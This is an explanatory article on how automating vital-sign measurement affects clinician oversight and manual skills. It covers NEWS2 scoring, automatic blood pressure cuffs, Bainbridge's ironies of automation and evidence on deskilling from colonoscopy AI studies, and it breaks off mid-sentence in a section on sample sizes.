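# Clinician oversight and deskilling in automated vital-sign monitoring

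## Vital signs, how they are taken, and what gets automated

Vital signs are measurements of the body's basic functions: pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen saturation. Clinicians usually read them together with the patient's level of consciousness. On a general hospital ward, a nurse or healthcare assistant typically takes one full set, called a spot check, every four to six hours, and more often if the patient is unwell. In intensive care, sensors stay on the patient and take readings every few seconds or minutes, which is called continuous monitoring. Both methods are meant to detect that a patient is getting worse while there is still time to intervene.

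Staff used to take vital signs with their fingers, a watch, a stethoscope and a glass thermometer. Machines now do a growing share of this work, and they can measure more often and more regularly than staff on a busy ward can. The worry is that automation could remove other benefits of measuring by hand. Nurses, midwives and doctors kept up their skill by using it. The few minutes they spent with each patient were part of relational care, meaning the talk, touch, attention and trust between patient and clinician. And when someone missed a deterioration, it was fairly clear whose job it had been to notice it.

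### Taking the signs by hand

To take a pulse, a nurse rests two or three fingers on the artery at the wrist and counts the beats against a watch. A fast pulse can mean infection, blood loss, heart failure or pain. A slow one may be normal in an athlete or in someone on beta blockers, but it can also point to hypothermia or a fault in the heart's conduction. The nurse can also feel things that the count leaves out, such as an irregular or feeble beat, or hot, cold or clammy skin.

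Blood pressure takes more practice to measure. The nurse wraps an inflatable cuff round the upper arm, pumps it up until it stops the flow of blood, then lets the air out slowly while listening with a stethoscope at the elbow. Tapping sounds begin at the systolic pressure, the peak of each heartbeat, and disappear at the diastolic pressure, the low point between beats. In acute illness the main concern is a low or falling systolic pressure.

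To measure breathing rate, a nurse needs only a watch and counts the rises of the chest for a full minute, preferably without telling the patient, because people tend to breathe differently when they know someone is counting. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), the main British guidance on vital signs, describes a raised rate as a powerful sign of acute illness in all patients. Pain, infection far from the lungs and disturbances in blood chemistry can all raise it. Watching the chest also shows the nurse how hard the patient is working to breathe.

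Clinicians take temperature with a thermometer in the ear, mouth or armpit, and in severe infection a low reading is as worrying as a high one. Oxygen saturation is the only vital sign with no manual method. Clinicians measure it with a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger. Without one, they can only look for blueness of the lips and fingertips, a crude sign that appears late.

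Staff assess consciousness by talking to the patient. In Britain, they grade it as alert, newly confused, responsive to voice, responsive only to pain, or unresponsive. New confusion can be subtle, because a patient may give coherent answers and still be disorientated or agitated in a way that is unusual for them. Someone who spoke to the same patient yesterday can spot this much more easily.

Nurses act on some signs that are never recorded as numbers. Petersen, Rasmussen and Rydahl-Hansen (2017), in *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score*, held five focus groups with 18 nurses from two acute wards in Copenhagen. The nurses described taking extra sets of observations on a gut feeling, which usually rested on something specific, such as skin colour, breathing pattern, sweating, or the patient's own report of distress. The researchers did not test how often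 such hunches are right, and focus groups with 18 volunteers nominated by head nurses could not show this. But the discussions do suggest that a round of observations also gives nurses a chance to look at their patients.

### From six readings to one number

An early warning score assigns points to each abnormal vital sign, and the total determines how urgently staff must respond. NEWS2 is the British version, for patients aged 16 and over who are not pregnant, and hospitals in other countries use it too. Each sign scores from 0 to 3, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points.

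The points rest partly on clinical opinion. The group that designed the original score in 2012 reviewed the weightings in existing systems and adjusted them by judgement. Researchers then tested the score and 33 others on 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 patient episodes. According to the Royal College of Physicians, the 2012 score did best at identifying patients who would die, have a cardiac arrest or go unexpectedly to intensive care within 24 hours.

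Take a patient who is awake and talking, and who has the following readings:

| Sign | Reading | Band on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic pressure | 105 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 a minute | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
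| **Total** | | | **7** |

Together, these readings reach 7, the threshold for continuous monitoring and for emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, though none is dramatic on its own.

Now suppose the nurse is in a hurry and writes 18 without counting the breaths, because that is a typical rate. A rate from 12 to 20 scores 0, so the total drops to 5. The patient still gets an urgent review, normally from a ward doctor or an acute team nurse, and observations at least every hour, but no longer gets the critical care team.

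The same habit does more harm at lower scores. If this patient's blood pressure and temperature were normal, the true score would be 5 but the recorded score would be 3. A score of 3 requires only an assessment by a registered nurse and another set of observations in four to six hours. The difference in risk is also larger at this end of the scale. Among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 5.5% of those who scored 0 to 4 on arrival died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5 or 6 and 13.3% of those who scored 7 or 8.

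A correctly calculated score can also miss changes in a patient's condition. The Danish nurses, who used a score closely related to NEWS2, pointed out that a patient's breathing could go from 25 to 44 breaths a minute without changing the score. The same is true of NEWS2, which gives 3 points for any rate of 25 or more. Pain earns no points, on the reasoning that it usually disturbs the other signs, but staff must still record it and respond to it. Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues (2025), in *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, list among the score's known limitations its reliance on "normal" physiological values, which some patients don't have even when well. In all such cases, the College says that a clinician's concern overrides the score, however low it is.

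### Four tasks a machine can take over

Taking observations involves four tasks: measuring, recording, interpreting, and calling for help or acting. A machine can take over any of these tasks without taking over the others.

Measurement is the most visible step that gets automated. An automatic cuff inflates itself and calculates blood pressure from pulsations in the cuff, so the nurse no longer listens with a stethoscope but still has to choose the right size, wrap the cuff and stand at the bedside. A robot can take over part of this bedside work. A wearable sensor, such as a chest patch, stays on the patient and measures continuously. A camera can estimate pulse and breathing rate without contact, from slight changes in skin colour and chest movements. All of these devices need clinical validation, which means testing them against a trusted reference in the intended patients to show that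 they measure what their makers say they do.

Staff once wrote vital signs on paper charts. Dall'Ora, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Nurses' 12-hour shifts and missed or delayed vital signs observations*, describe a large English hospital where nurses enter the readings on handheld devices at the bedside, and the resulting database is the only official record. A person still handles each reading in that system, but a wearable or networked cuff can send readings straight to the record without anyone having to look at them first.

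Nurses can interpret vital signs by fixed rules without a computer, by adding up a NEWS2 score on paper. Software does the same sum without arithmetic errors, and the College sees advantages in this as long as the bands and thresholds stay the same. Programs that produce predictive scores go further. They combine vital signs already on record with other data, such as blood tests, to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate. A nurse can check a NEWS2 total in a few seconds but has no comparable way to check a statistical model with dozens of inputs. This leaves room for automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, despite other evidence that it is wrong.

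The last task begins with escalation, which means passing a worrying finding to someone with the authority and skill to act on it. Wearables, camera systems and predictive scores can all send alerts on their own, but someone has to decide where to set the trigger. The 2012 version of the College's score treated one extreme reading as equal to a total of 5. A later analysis of patient records found that escalating on single extreme readings would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more bad outcomes, so the 2017 version gives these readings a lower level of alert. Triggers that are too sensitive also cause alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or not at all after many alarms that needed no action.

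For treatment that follows an alert, designers usually keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the machine's output before it takes effect. That person may still lack the time, information or skill to disagree.

### What manual observations are like in practice

It is tempting to compare these machines with an attentive nurse who counts every breath and is never late. Hospital records describe something else.

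Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs*, analysed nearly 2.9 million sets of observations from 32 wards of one English hospital between 2012 and 2015. The hospital's protocol based the interval between sets on each patient's score. The researchers called a set delayed if it was late by more than a third of that interval, and missed if it was late by more than two thirds. On average, 31.3% of sets were delayed, including 17.1% that were missed. For patients with scores above 5, the sickest group, 53.5% were delayed, including 44% that were missed.

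Part of that gap comes from the definition. A set due in one hour counts as missed once it is 40 minutes late, whereas a set due in twelve hours has about eight hours' grace. Even so, the patients with short intervals are the ones for whom 40 minutes may matter. Dall’Ora and colleagues found nearly identical percentages for the sickest patients, but they used records from the same hospital over the same three years, so their result provides little independent confirmation. *Motif discovery in hospital ward vital signs observation networks* (2024) provides better support. Its literature review covers 19 studies of how often and how completely wards take observations, and several of them report shortcomings in both.

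Staff shortages explain some of the lateness, though less than one might expect. In Redfern and colleagues' analysis, each extra hour of registered nursing per patient per day was associated with a rate of missed observations about 1.7% lower. An extra hour from nursing assistants was associated with a rate 4.6% lower, but not for the sickest patients. The differences between wards were far larger, from 5.5% missed on a surgical high-care ward to 45% in neurological rehabilitation. Some omissions are deliberate. Nurses in earlier research reported letting patients sleep, and the Copenhagen nurses said that in busy periods they often set the schedule aside and saw the sickest patients first, as long as they felt this was safe. Other observations are missed because the patient is away having a scan. A missed observation can therefore reflect neglect, overload or a sensible decision, and the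 database doesn't show which.

The nurses in the English hospital already had the handheld devices, too. Automating the record evidently did not get the observations done on time.

Briggs, Kostakis and colleagues (2024), in *Safer and more efficient vital signs monitoring protocols*, timed staff on 16 randomly chosen wards at four hospitals. Taking a set of vital signs took 5 minutes and 1 second on average, including finding the equipment and walking to the patient. Registered nurses and assistants were about equally fast. On a ward of 30 patients with observations every six hours, that comes to about ten hours of staff time a day.

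Some of those hours add little to safety. When the same team examined records from more than 400,000 admissions, it found that for low-risk patients the risk of a bad outcome differed little between 4 hours and 24 hours after the last set of vital signs. This makes the lateness figures less worrying, at least for patients with low scores, and suggests that a hospital could free up time by observing stable patients less often, without buying any machine. However, Briggs and colleagues caution that important exchanges between nurses and patients happen during observations, and they advise against any new monitoring process that would eliminate those exchanges.

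It is harder to establish how often staff guess vital signs than how often they take them late, because the time stamps in the large timing studies show when someone entered a number but not whether they measured it. Nursing research has repeatedly found records that are inaccurate, incomplete or even falsified. Breathing rate is probably the reading most open to guessing, because on many wards no device supplies it, and counting for a full minute would take a fifth of the average time for the whole set. A column of identical 16s or 18s on a chart is a familiar warning sign.

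Prompt and accurate readings would still not guarantee a response. An earlier analysis at the Copenhagen hospital covered 144 serious adverse events, such as cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths. Staff had followed the whole protocol in 12 of them. Monitoring was late in 81%, and only half of the patients with scores of 9 or more saw a senior doctor or the emergency team. The analysis included only cases that had gone badly wrong, so it probably overstates how often the system fails on an ordinary day. Nurses explained that so many patients on the medical ward had raised scores that telling a doctor about each one seemed unrealistic. A machine that produced more scores, more punctually, would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

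### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument for caution about automating observations comes from outside medicine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied the control rooms of industrial plants, where automatic systems ran the process and human operators stood by in case of trouble. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating a process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them.

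She reasons that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which tend to be the regular and predictable parts. The operator keeps the rest, and has to watch that the machine is working and take over when it is not.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may be inexperienced again at the controls. People also retrieve knowledge less easily the less they use it, and in Bainbridge's view it develops only through practice with feedback. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average at that point. Automation leaves them with the rare, hard cases and removes the frequent, easy ones on which they used to practise.

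Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace this constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators also lose their sense of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

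Deskilling happens when a clinician loses a skill because a machine now does the task. Never-skilling happens when a trainee doesn't acquire the skill because a machine did the task from the start. Bainbridge described never-skilling without using the term. She wrote that the first generation of automated plants might be relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If the same holds for hospitals, a new device will look better in its early years than in later ones, because the staff who supervise it at first learned to do the task by hand.

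The analogy with plant operators has limits. An operator steers a process from moment to moment and must judge timing finely, while a nurse taking a blood pressure makes a single measurement, so the nurse's skill may fade more slowly or come back more quickly. If an automated cuff fails, a ward with a second one can swap it in and doesn't need the stethoscope. The analogy also holds only if nurses were really practising a skill when they took vital signs by hand. Bainbridge noted that plant managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A nurse who enters a respiratory rate of 18 from habit is already doing this, and loses little skill when a sensor takes over the counting.

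Her argument seems to me strongest for interpretation. Clinicians learn to recognise that a patient's colour is worse than yesterday, or that a reading cannot be right, only through practice and feedback, and a spare device cannot replace that skill. Her paper is about industrial plants, so finding out whether clinicians have lost such skills requires evidence from hospitals.

Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that was clearly unrealistic, practice on a simulator. She also saw that the most successful systems, where people rarely need to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. For a hospital, this would mean paying staff to rehearse a technique they almost never use, an expense that becomes harder to justify as the machine works better.

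## The automatic blood pressure cuff and the loss of manual skills

Hospitals have used automatic blood pressure cuffs for decades, much longer than chest patches, cameras or predictive software. If automation weakens manual skills, the effect should be easiest to find with these cuffs. A nurse who once took every blood pressure with a stethoscope may now go weeks without taking one that way, and a student may qualify after practising the manual method mainly on classmates.

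This matters because the automatic cuff can't do everything the stethoscope can. The difference comes from how each method determines systolic and diastolic pressure.

### Two ways of measuring blood pressure

For a manual reading, the patient rests for a few minutes and then keeps still and quiet, with a bare arm supported at heart level. The nurse chooses a cuff whose inflatable part reaches about four fifths of the way round the arm. Before using the stethoscope, the nurse feels the pulse at the wrist, pumps up the cuff until the pulse disappears, and notes the pressure, which is a rough systolic reading. This estimate matters because in some people, especially those with high blood pressure, the sounds in the stethoscope fade out for a stretch below the systolic pressure and then come back. A nurse who starts listening inside that silent gap will record a systolic pressure that is much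 too low.

The nurse then places the stethoscope over the artery at the elbow, pumps the cuff to about 30 mmHg above the rough estimate, and lets the pressure fall by 2 or 3 mmHg a second. The tapping sounds come from spurts of blood passing through the squeezed artery. They soften into swishing or thumping as the cuff loosens, and stop when the artery stays open. The nurse has to remember the pressure at the first tap while listening for the last sound.

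Manual blood pressure readings were imperfect even when everybody took them. It is easy to let the air out of the cuff too fast. If the pulse is 60 beats a minute and the pressure drops by 10 mmHg a second, it falls 10 mmHg between beats, so the systolic reading can be almost 10 mmHg too low. Nurses and doctors also round to the nearest ten, or hear the sounds at the pressure they expect from the last entry on the chart.

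Most automatic cuffs use oscillometry, which relies on a pressure sensor connected to the cuff instead of detecting sounds. With each heartbeat the artery swells slightly and causes a small ripple in the cuff pressure. The ripples are faint when the cuff is tight, grow as it loosens, and shrink again as it goes slack. They are largest when the cuff pressure is close to the mean arterial pressure, the average over a whole heartbeat.

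Suppose the largest ripple measures 2 mmHg and occurs at a cuff pressure of 93 mmHg. The device takes 93 as the mean pressure. A simple program might then define the systolic pressure as the point above the mean where the ripple was 55% of its largest size (1.1 mmHg), and the diastolic pressure as the point below the mean where it was 75% (1.5 mmHg). If ripples of those sizes occurred at 120 and 80, the screen shows 120/80.

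Manufacturers choose these percentages by comparing their devices with stethoscope readings in groups of volunteers, and they usually keep the exact formula secret. Validation standards set how closely the readings must agree. The systolic and diastolic figures on the screen are therefore estimates, which work well for patients whose ripples resemble the volunteers'. For these patients the automatic cuff has advantages, since it deflates at a steady rate, doesn't round to the nearest ten, and works just as well in a noisy ward.

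### When the automatic cuff is unreliable

An irregular pulse is the best-known problem for automatic cuffs. In atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, beats vary in strength and spacing, so the ripples in cuff pressure no longer rise and fall smoothly and the device can mistake one strong beat for the peak. Uneven beats also complicate manual readings, but a nurse with a stethoscope can hear the irregularity, let the air out more slowly and average several readings.

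Very low pressure is also a problem because the ripples may be too faint for the sensor to separate from background noise. The device may reinflate several times, show an error or, worse, display a believable but wrong number. The sounds in the stethoscope can also become faint when a patient is in shock. The nurse can then feel for the wrist pulse as the cuff deflates and note the pressure at which it returns, but this gives only the systolic pressure. Movement such as shivering, a tremor or a bumpy ambulance ride adds ripples that don't come from the heartbeat.

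If the cuff is the wrong size, repeating the reading manually with the same cuff does not correct the error. A cuff that is too small gives readings that are too high, and one that is too large gives readings that are too low, whether they are taken by a machine or with a stethoscope. Someone has to notice that the cuff is the wrong size and replace it.

A modest error in a cuff reading can change a patient's care. On the NEWS2 chart, a systolic pressure of 90 or below scores 3 points, while 101 to 110 scores 1. If the automatic cuff shows 102 for a patient whose true pressure is 88, the total is two points too low, and the reading does not trigger the separate alert for a single extreme value.

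If a patient's pulse prevents an automatic cuff from working, a spare won't help, because it uses the same method. The ward then needs someone who can measure blood pressure manually with a stethoscope.

Nurses seem to know that automatic readings can be wrong. Areia, King and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 nurses and 15 patients on a surgical ward in Oxford in 2018 and 2019 for *Experiences of current vital signs monitoring practices and views of wearable monitoring*. The nurses often described checking blood pressure by hand when the automatic result was out of the normal range. One nurse, who had been qualified for nine years, thought the machine was less accurate than a manual reading when pressure was extremely low or high. Another would recheck a pulse of 155 or a breathing rate of 8 by hand. A third pointed out that a monitor can't show whether a pulse feels bounding or weak.

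These nurses still used their manual skills, and used them where the automatic cuff is weakest. But in nearly all their examples, an abnormal reading prompted the manual check. This habit catches false alarms but misses the patient whose pressure is 88 when the screen shows a harmless 118, unless the nurse notices something else that doesn't fit. The interviews also can't show how accurate the manual checks were. A nurse who picks up a stethoscope only for the sickest patients gets little practice on easier ones, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

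### What clinicians say about losing skills

A good way to test manual skill is to have a nurse and an examiner listen to the same heartbeats through a stethoscope with two sets of earpieces. Each writes down a pressure without seeing the other's figure, and the nurse passes if the two agree within, say, 5 mmHg. The nurse can also be tested without a patient, on a training arm set to a known pressure. Pass rates from such tests are stronger evidence than clinicians' self-reports. A poor pass rate would show that clinicians lack the skill, but researchers would have to test the same people before and after the machine arrived to show that they had lost it.

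In wealthy countries, the chance to measure nurses' manual skills before they use automatic cuffs has mostly gone, because today's nurses trained with the cuffs already on the ward. The Oxford researchers interviewed each nurse once and did not test anyone. Direct evidence is scarce even for newer technology. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases for research on doctors who use AI in diagnosis and based the review's main findings on nine primary studies. Only one, on colonoscopy, measured how well doctors worked without the AI after a period of using it. Because Sánchez was looking for studies of doctors and diagnostic AI, the review would not have included a before-and-after study of nurses and blood pressure cuffs, and it can't settle whether one exists.

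Interviews are the next best source and give specific examples of skills people believe they have lost. *Building a house without foundations?* (McLennan, Fiske and Celi, 2024) reports interviews with 59 intensive care professionals in 24 countries, including 41 doctors and 11 nurses. Many worried that junior staff were becoming too reliant on technology. Two nurses said they used to calculate doses of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, on paper every hour. One thought she had forgotten how to do it quickly and asked what she would do if the computer went down. A pharmacist worried about doctors who now pick a ready-made prescription from a menu instead of writing out the drug, dose and diluent themselves.

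None of these examples involves taking vital signs, and very few of the people interviewed were using AI. The skills they described had faded because of ordinary hospital software. But one finding is relevant to vital signs. In most of the fully computerised units, staff still had to verify the automatically recorded data at regular intervals, but participants said people often confirmed large amounts of it without checking in detail. Clinicians could plausibly lose the habit of asking whether a reading makes sense in this way, even if their stethoscope technique stayed perfect.

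For *How nursing informatization impacts nurses' humanistic caring*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 nurses at a hospital in Nanjing. Two said they had gradually come to depend on the systems instead of their own judgement, and four said they sometimes knew the data better than the patient. The researchers recruited only nurses with at least five years' experience and excluded trainees, so the study provides no evidence about never-skilling.

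Surveys cover more people in less detail. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reported a survey of US health workers, published in June 2026, in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Worry is a poor measure of skill, because people can fear a loss that hasn't happened, and those who have lost a skill may not realise it until they need it. The question was also about AI, and few nurses would think of a blood pressure cuff as AI.

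Opinion pieces claim more than their evidence supports. *Vital signs*, an article in the British Journal of Nursing written after the first wave of COVID-19, asked whether taking vital signs had become a forgotten skill. It cited research from 1999 and 2000 in which at least 60% of cardiac arrests on wards were potentially avoidable. But its author was frustrated by audits that showed patients clearly and gradually deteriorating before they died. Somebody must have measured and recorded the signs for an audit to show that, so the failure was in the response.

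### The Polish colonoscopy study

The closest thing to a direct measurement of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Software can now analyse the video as the doctor works and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

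Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months or so before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change to give doctors time to get used to it.

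All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Before the software arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were comparable, about one in 17 patients in the later group had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

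The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres, and among the doctors whose results the researchers could chart, only four improved. But the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. The doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. There is no sign in these results that doctors began to miss the most serious growths, but the numbers are too small to be reassuring.

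The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused, and feel less responsible, when they work without it. They point to an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the software was running. The researchers did not measure attention themselves. Co-author Marcin Romańczyk said the team could not tell whether doctors saw less or examined patients differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, a Czech news article.

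There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused the drop. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Among the differences they did record, the later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

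The most serious objection is that doctors may have looked less carefully in the second period because they were busier. The four centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without the software. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off the waiting list. Data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, when most of the looking happens, would help check this, but the researchers had none.

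The results from the assisted days strengthen this objection. In the same busy months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was more than they found without it but less than the 28.4% found before it was introduced, although that drop could be chance. In randomised trials, such software has typically raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If it did the same here, something else must have lowered detection on both assisted and unassisted days. Possible causes include deskilling, longer lists and a different mix of patients.

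### Later results

A Norwegian trial with a better design found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The result conflicts with the Polish study's, but Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo co-wrote both papers, so the two do not come from rival groups.

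The Norwegians counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which they could do without waiting for laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed the same.

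This null result is weaker than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be most of the Polish drop. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They also had more than a year of extra practice by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

Both studies could also be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians tested doctors after taking it away altogether. Doctors may look less hard while the software is usually available and recover once it is gone. If so, the Polish doctors were making less effort or paying less attention, but still had the skill.

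Other work is somewhat reassuring but inconclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without software held steady after the software was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, called the result a reassuring signal, but three years is again long enough for doctors to improve through experience alone. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, judged the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Sánchez seems about right to class findings that rest on a single study, or on before-and-after comparisons like the Polish one, as a "signal", meaning a reason to investigate further.

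### From colonoscopy to blood pressure

The Polish result doesn't transfer directly to the blood pressure cuff. The colonoscopy software only adds a marker to the screen, so the doctor still holds the camera and watches the image, whereas an automatic cuff removes the listening entirely. The Polish doctors also kept working without the software in nearly half of their examinations, and the whole study lasted about six months. People with decades of experience don't forget a skill in three months if they still use it several times a week, so if the software did reduce their detection, disuse is an unlikely explanation.

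The main worry with blood pressure measurement is that clinicians will lose the manual skill through disuse. A nurse who hasn't used a stethoscope to take a reading for two years may deflate the cuff too fast or fail to recognise the silent gap, even when concentrating hard. The colonoscopy research doesn't show how quickly the skill fades or how much practice it takes to restore it.

The research is more relevant to how well nurses notice signs of illness. A doctor looking for polyps has to stay alert for something that is usually absent, and so does a nurse glancing over a patient whose monitor shows normal numbers. If people search less carefully once they are used to a machine searching with them, nurses might stop looking for grey skin or laboured breathing well before they forget how to take a blood pressure. This would be hard to detect from hospital records, because vital signs would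 still be recorded and most of the readings would be correct.

The Polish doctors' long experience also did not obviously protect them, so a hospital would be wrong to assume that only its newest staff are at risk.

### Skills that can safely lapse

Losing a skill does not always matter. *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth's news article on the Polish study, quoted Robert Wachter, head of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who sees whether deskilling matters as the big question. He pointed out that the stethoscope itself made older methods obsolete, and that many doctors would now struggle to examine a heart and lungs as doctors did in the eighteenth century.

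*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a talk in which Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, an American hospital group, made a similar case from his own career. Chehade used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the new techniques had improved so much that surgeons could deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

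His example shows only that the old skill became less necessary because the new method could eventually be used to handle many, though not necessarily all, of its own complications. Some patients presumably still need open surgery, so somebody has to be able to do it. Oscillometry still has its equivalent problem, since a badly irregular pulse can make its readings inaccurate.

Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, gave Rosenbluth a different reason for caution. He said people have to keep supervising an algorithm because its performance can change as conditions change after training. The formula in a blood pressure cuff is less likely to go out of date, but tubes leak and sensors drift, and someone still has to notice these faults.

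These arguments suggest that clinicians should keep a skill if they need it when the machine fails, or need it to notice that the machine has failed, and that they can lose other skills.

| Skill | Needed when the automatic cuff fails? | Needed to notice the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a mercury column | No, a dial gauge will do | No |
| Measuring with a stethoscope | Yes, if the patient's pulse defeats the automatic method | Sometimes, to check a doubtful reading |
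| Feeling the pulse | Yes, for a rate and a rough systolic pressure | Yes, an irregular or weak pulse is a warning |
| Choosing the right cuff | Yes, manual readings depend on it too | Yes, the wrong size gives a believable wrong number |
| Judging whether a number fits the patient | Yes | Yes |

The test also shows who needs which skill. A failure can go unnoticed at any bedside, so everyone who takes observations should be able to feel a pulse, choose a cuff and question a reading. Once somebody has noticed a problem, a colleague can come and measure the pressure with a stethoscope, so a ward might need only two or three people on each shift who are very good at it. This would be cheaper than keeping everyone in practice, and possibly safer, because those few would do it often. It would fail in a small clinic or a patient's home, where there is no colleague to call. A midwife who checks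 a baby's heartbeat by ear may be in the same position.

### Ways to keep manual skills

Scheduled manual readings are the simplest remedy and follow Bainbridge's advice to operate by hand for a short time in every shift. Each nurse might take one blood pressure a day with a stethoscope. The Polish study tested this idea by accident, and its results are discouraging. Its doctors worked without the software in 648 of 1,382 examinations, far more unassisted practice than any ward would schedule, and their unassisted results still got worse. If the software caused the decline, regular practice did not prevent it. This may be true only of attention, though, and scheduled practice could still preserve a manual technique that would otherwise go unused.

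Practice also needs feedback, which a manual reading alone doesn't provide. The nurse should therefore take a manual reading and write it down before using the automatic cuff. A nurse who sees the automatic reading first is likely to hear the sounds where that reading leads them to expect them. A large difference between the two readings is a reason to repeat both, since either could be wrong. Budzyń and colleagues mention a related idea, "cognitive forcing", as a topic for future studies. It usually requires clinicians to commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's output.

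Simulation solves the feedback problem, because the trainer sets the pressure on the training arm and knows the right answer. It can also reproduce the cases that matter most, such as an irregular pulse or a systolic pressure of 70, which a nurse might otherwise meet only a few times a year and always in a hurry. Airline pilots get special training for a similar reason, to keep up their manual flying skills despite the autopilot. But simulation is likely to be better for technique than for judgement, because a plastic arm can't show signs such as shivering or a grey face. None of the colonoscopy studies tested simulation, so the case for it here rests on reasoning and the comparison with pilots.

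For trainees, the obvious policy is to teach the manual method first and introduce the machine later. The evidence from colonoscopy seems at first to point the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so the two groups could easily have differed in talent or teaching. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial also gained from the software and showed no clear loss afterwards.

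However, those Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they joined the trial. They had learned the manual skill first, so their results are compatible with a manual-first policy. Trainees can also learn from detection software, because it marks polyps they may have overlooked. An automatic cuff only displays two numbers, so a student who starts with it will not learn to listen with a stethoscope along the way.

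On this evidence, a hospital has most reason to teach trainees the manual method, because they will certainly lack a skill that nobody teaches them. The next priority would be simulation once or twice a year for a few designated nurses on each ward. Daily manual readings for everybody would take the most time, and the Polish results cast some doubt on this option.

### How to tell whether a skill is fading

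A hospital can find out whether its staff are losing the skill of measuring blood pressure manually if it checks enough readings. For example, it might count a manual reading as accurate if it is within 5 mmHg of an examiner's, then test whether the share of accurate readings on its wards falls from 85% this year to 70% later.

It has to decide how much error to accept. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. The number of readings needed in each period is then approximately

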